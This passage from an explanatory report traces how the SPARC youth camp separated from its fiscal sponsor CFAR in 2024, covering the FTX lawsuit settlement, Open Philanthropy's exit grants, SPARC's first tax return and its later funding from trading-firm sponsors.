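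SPARC could have been in trouble even if the $350,000 was safe. A court might have frozen CFAR's accounts during a legal dispute, when the organizers had to pay for dormitories. CFAR might also have run out of unrestricted money and laid off the staff who paid SPARC's bills. Because SPARC was not a legal entity, it could not have gone to court to defend its share. It would have had to rely on CFAR, on its donors or on California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state.

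None of this seems to have happened. The defendants and the estate agreed in June to extend the deadline for the defendants' response, and later settled the case for $1.7 million. Lightcone Infrastructure wrote that the money came from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, and from an organization connected with Tallinn's grantmaking. In return, Tallinn expected to withhold half of any later donations to Lightcone until they added up to $1.29 million, so the cost fell mainly on Lightcone's future income. Legal fees took about another 15% of what FTX had given. There is no sign that SPARC's money went toward the settlement or the fees.

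If CFAR had needed to repay everything, it would have had a much harder time finding someone to cover the bill. Effective Ventures, a British charity that also received money from FTX in 2022, returned about $4.2 million, according to a regulator's report that appears in *Habryka's Quick takes*.

Habryka had wanted to start a research institute, but the FTX estate's lawsuit made Lightcone "a particularly bad fit" as its umbrella organization. The same reasoning applied to CFAR and anything it sponsored. SPARC's organizers formed their own corporation in July 2024, two months after the estate sued, though they are not known to have said the two were connected.

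Being part of CFAR had also become a possible obstacle to funding for the camp. Habryka wrote that by late 2024 Open Philanthropy could not recommend that its main backer, Good Ventures, support an organization that did almost any "rationality community building", even as a small part of its work. He was describing Lightcone's situation and did not mention SPARC. But CFAR's main purpose is to run rationality workshops, so the same rule could have applied to a grant made to the camp through CFAR.

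### CFAR's return to workshops

In November 2025 CFAR held its first full workshop since 2022, which began a pilot for a new style of program. CFAR planned about four workshops for 2026, the first in or near Austin, Texas, from 21 to 25 January.

CFAR is now much smaller than it was when it lost Open Philanthropy's support. When it made its appeal at the end of 2025, it had about $129,000, enough for four months. All its instructors and curriculum developers now work part-time for an hourly wage, whereas most of this work was once full-time. CFAR lost about $28,400 on the November workshop and expected to lose about $130,600 on workshops in 2026.

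CFAR still owns a venue in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, which it bought in 2018 with help from an $800,000 grant. The venue has cost CFAR money since 2020 because CFAR has run fewer programs there and found few outside customers. Selling it would fund a few years of work at the current scale, but CFAR would rather keep it and rent it out.

CFAR also has to find a different kind of donor, because Salamon no longer wants to raise money by promising that workshops will help with AI risk. If CFAR can't support itself under the new approach, she plans to close it rather than go back to the old one.

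## SPARC becomes its own charity

SPARC was the second youth camp to leave CFAR. ESPR, the European camp modelled on SPARC, had left five years earlier, although it had depended on CFAR far more than SPARC had.

### ESPR leaves first

CFAR created and ran ESPR. In 2016 Open Philanthropy set aside $120,000 of a larger grant to CFAR for an eight-day pilot. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* describes the pilot as "run by CFAR" and SPARC as a camp that CFAR "has helped run". The next year, according to Good Ventures' *CFAR — European Summer Program on Rationality* (2017), Open Philanthropy gave CFAR a separate grant of $340,000 over two years for ESPR, which had become a two-week workshop with about 40 students.

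That money was due to run out in 2019, the year Jan Kulveit took over the camp. CFAR announced the change and gave confidence in Kulveit as its only reason. He had organized a summer school on AI alignment and cofounded three businesses. He had also been strategy director of the Czech effective altruism association, which already handled logistics for many of CFAR's European workshops, so he knew people who could do the practical work. Operations moved that year to a new organization in Czechia, according to ESPR's *FAQ*.

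Open Philanthropy then gave $510,000 over two years directly to ESPR, 50% more than in 2017, and noted that the camp had recently become "institutionally independent" of CFAR. In 2022 it recommended another $4,715,000, according to Good Ventures, partly for a residency program in London for former students. That grant was more than two and a half times the size of its recorded grants for SPARC combined. ESPR's organizers now run several camps a year in Europe and Asia under the name FABRIC. Leaving CFAR evidently didn't hurt their fundraising, though Open Philanthropy was so keen to support them that it might have funded the same growth through CFAR.

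To leave, ESPR had to replace almost everything CFAR supplied, including the people in charge. By 2024 SPARC already had a director, teachers and organizers, and its own history with its main funder. It lacked a corporation, tax-exempt status, a bank account and someone to keep the books.

This was the smaller job, and the organizers could probably have done it years earlier, but they may not have wanted to. Kulveit took on ESPR intending to build it up, whereas SPARC's volunteers had other careers and a sponsor that did their paperwork, apparently for free at first.

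### The new corporation

SPARC's first tax return, as Siviq reproduces it, covers 25 July to 31 December 2024. The organizers presumably incorporated SPARC on 25 July. They filed the 990-EZ, a shorter form for charities with receipts under $200,000 and assets under $500,000.

The corporation reported that its main activities in those five months were completing its legal formation, obtaining 501(c)(3) status and registering with the state. Its stated purpose is to give talented young people an "extraordinary education" in applying quantitative skills to the world. The statement doesn't mention rationality, AI or effective altruism, so the organizers could change the curriculum a great deal without changing the charity's purpose.

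The return lists three people, none of them paid:

| Name | Position | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Yan Zhang | President | 2 |
| Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi | Director | 0.5 |
| Xun David Yu | Treasurer | 5 |

"Director" here probably means a member of the board, since Zhang directs the camp. The hours are averages for work on the corporation and probably include little teaching or planning for the camp. Yu, who keeps the books and signed the return, did two-thirds of the reported work.

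The corporation received $180,000 and spent none of it that year. The public version of the return omits the donor's name, but the amount matches an August 2024 grant from Open Philanthropy. *SPARC — General Support* (2024) describes that grant as an exit grant to give the camp "operational support". Of Open Philanthropy's recorded grants for SPARC, it is the first made to SPARC itself and the first for general support. Because the money went directly to SPARC, Open Philanthropy no longer had to restrict it to the camp.

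SPARC usually meets in late July and early August, so the 2024 camp probably took place around the time the corporation was formed. Someone other than the new charity must have paid for the camp, almost certainly CFAR, out of the two-year grant from August 2022. The charity also didn't pay for its own formation in 2024. CFAR or one of the organizers may have covered the legal costs, or the bill may have come later. SPARC uses cash accounting, which records an expense only when it is paid, so a bill paid in January 2025 would not appear in the 2024 return.

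### The money CFAR still held

If any of the 2022 grant was left after the 2024 camp, CFAR doesn't seem to have passed it on that year. CFAR's 2024 tax return shows only $1,000 in grants to US organizations, and everything SPARC's corporation received came from the exit grant. Either SPARC had spent its money by 31 December or CFAR still held some of it.

CFAR's accounts limit how much that could have been. Its restricted funds for all purposes fell from $2,553,562 to $542,326 during 2024, and most of the remaining money could have belonged to Lightcone. CFAR had only $36,461 in unrestricted net assets, so it had very little money of its own if it needed to replace funds it was holding for a project.

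CFAR also reported spending $1,045,696 on its "main workshops and research" in 2024, although it held no full workshop that year. That figure may well include SPARC, but the return doesn't mention it.

CFAR also reported $150,000 of income as "administrative OH" (presumably overhead), which bears on whether it charged for its services. A charity wouldn't normally count a transfer between two of its own projects as income, so this looks like a payment from an outside organization. It can't have come from SPARC's new corporation, which spent nothing.

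CFAR could have transferred a balance in 2025, but SPARC's return for that year was not yet available in June 2026, when Siviq's *Summer Program for Applied Rationality* listed only SPARC's first return. The missing return isn't a sign of trouble, because the normal deadline is in mid-May, charities can get six more months, and databases take time to catch up. Without it, the cost of the 2025 camp is unknown for now.

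In November 2025, sixteen months after SPARC incorporated, CFAR still listed the camp among the projects it "fiscally sponsors." Most likely nobody had updated the list, though it would have been accurate if CFAR still held some of SPARC's money. SPARC's home page describes the camp as a registered charity and gives the new corporation's tax number.

### Why 2024

SPARC was incorporated about ten weeks after the FTX estate sued CFAR, and the exit grant came in August. The organizers don't appear to have explained the timing publicly.

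The lawsuit could have been the trigger, since ten weeks is long enough for volunteers to find a lawyer, choose a board and file the papers. The lack of a transfer in 2024 suggests they weren't rushing to get SPARC's money away from CFAR, but it isn't conclusive. CFAR may have had nothing left to transfer, or may have worried that sending money to a new corporation during a lawsuit would look like hiding it from creditors.

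The end of the 2022 grant fits the timing at least as well. The grant was due to run out in August 2024 regardless of the lawsuit, and the organizers were probably discussing the next one by spring. If they learned then that the next grant would be the last, they had a good reason to incorporate, because they would soon need new donors and could raise money more easily with their own tax status and accounts. Open Philanthropy may also have preferred not to send more money to CFAR, though it didn't strictly need a new corporation, since it had made all its earlier SPARC grants through CFAR. The end of the grant is enough to explain a change in 2024, and the lawsuit may have made the organizers less willing to delay it.

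When Open Philanthropy stopped funding SPARC, it was also ending its support for FABRIC, which had been independent of CFAR for about five years. *FABRIC General Support 2024* (2024) describes an exit grant of $582,000 to FABRIC, enough for about a year. CFAR's troubles are therefore a poor explanation for SPARC's loss of funding, and SPARC would probably have lost this funder even if it had also left CFAR in 2019.

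### Paying for the camp since

In their 2026 appeal on Manifund, the organizers put the cost of SPARC at $100,000 to $150,000 a year. This pays for about 30 students for 11 days, which at the upper end is around $450 per student per day. The camp cost about $91,000 in 2015, and consumer prices have risen by more than a third since then, so its inflation-adjusted cost has probably not changed much.

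It is far less than the $350,000 a year that Open Philanthropy gave from 2022. The organizers may have been saving part of that grant or spending it on other things. SPARC has helped former students run mathematics competitions at their colleges and set up retreats for programmers and writers, and it has helped international and lower-income students apply to American colleges. With FABRIC, it also runs a camp called WARP, which alternates between Europe and the United States. The appeal doesn't give a separate cost for any of these activities.

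At the upper estimate of the camp's cost, the exit grant would have paid for one camp, presumably the one in 2025, and left $30,000. For 2026, the organizers reported $120,000 from unnamed "quant sponsors", firms that trade in financial markets using mathematical models. That would cover a cheap year, but would fall $30,000 short in an expensive one. The organizers planned to use money from Manifund for students' own projects during and after the camp, so the camp itself didn't depend on the Manifund appeal.

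The organizers wrote that they wanted to avoid having these firms as their only sponsors, but didn't say why. One obvious risk is that trading firms could all cut their sponsorship in the same bad year. The firms also recruit mathematicians, so they have an interest in what SPARC's students do next, and a camp with only one kind of sponsor would find it harder to refuse a sponsor's request. The trading industry is already visible at the camp: a former Jane Street trader teaches the class on markets, one of the staff works at Hudson River Trading, and someone from Citadel has given a guest talk. This doesn't mean that the sponsors influence the teaching. The camp also has classes on AI safety, and Anthropic has supplied a speaker.

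There is also a legal reason. US law treats SPARC as a public charity for its first five years, wherever its money comes from. After that, it normally has to show that at least a third of its support comes from the public, and a company's gifts count only up to 2% of the total. If SPARC raised $750,000 over five years, with $600,000 from two trading firms and the rest from many small donors, each firm's gifts would count for only $15,000, so public support would be $180,000, or 24%. That is above a 10% minimum, so SPARC could still argue for public status on other grounds. If it failed, it would become a private foundation, with stricter rules and less generous tax deductions for some donors. While SPARC was a CFAR project, only CFAR had to pass this test.

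### What SPARC gained and what it took on

The clearest gain from separation is protection from CFAR's debts. CFAR ended 2024 owing $22.5 million, about 97% of the value of its assets. Its net assets had fallen by 87% in a year, to $578,787, partly because of $1.92 million in legal settlement expenses. CFAR's creditors normally have no claim on money donated to SPARC's corporation, but the separation doesn't protect anything CFAR may still hold for the camp.

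SPARC can also sign its own contracts, choose its own bank and spend its money without CFAR's approval. CFAR seems to have interfered little, so this may have changed the organizers' legal position more than their daily work. Outsiders can also now see SPARC's income and spending in a public return, where previously they were included in CFAR's totals.

As its own charity, SPARC is now responsible for whatever goes wrong at the camp. If a student is seriously hurt, the family can sue a charity whose only known assets at the end of 2024 were $180,000 in cash, so good insurance matters a lot. SPARC also needs a reserve, because CFAR is no longer there to cover an overrun as it did in 2015. Its exit grant was too small to leave much of a reserve after paying for a camp.

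Someone also has to do the administrative work every year. If Yu continued to spend five hours a week on it, that would come to 260 unpaid hours a year, or six and a half weeks of full-time work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy paid for a manager at CFAR to free SPARC's volunteers from this kind of work, but they have had to take some of it back since SPARC became its own charity.

SPARC seems to need CFAR's teachers less than it once did. In 2026, the organizers described a staff that included employees of Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, as well as graduate students in several fields. They mentioned nobody from CFAR. SPARC scheduled that year's camp for 22 July to 1 August at California State University, East Bay.

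But the camp still depends heavily on a few people, especially Zhang, a mathematics professor at San Jose State University. Zhang is both director of the camp and president of the corporation, and answers to only two other listed board members or officers. The organizers think SPARC would most likely end because the instructors had moved on to other projects, which they don't expect in the next few years. If that had happened while CFAR was the sponsor, CFAR could still have held the money and looked for new organizers, but now the people who might leave include those who run the charity.
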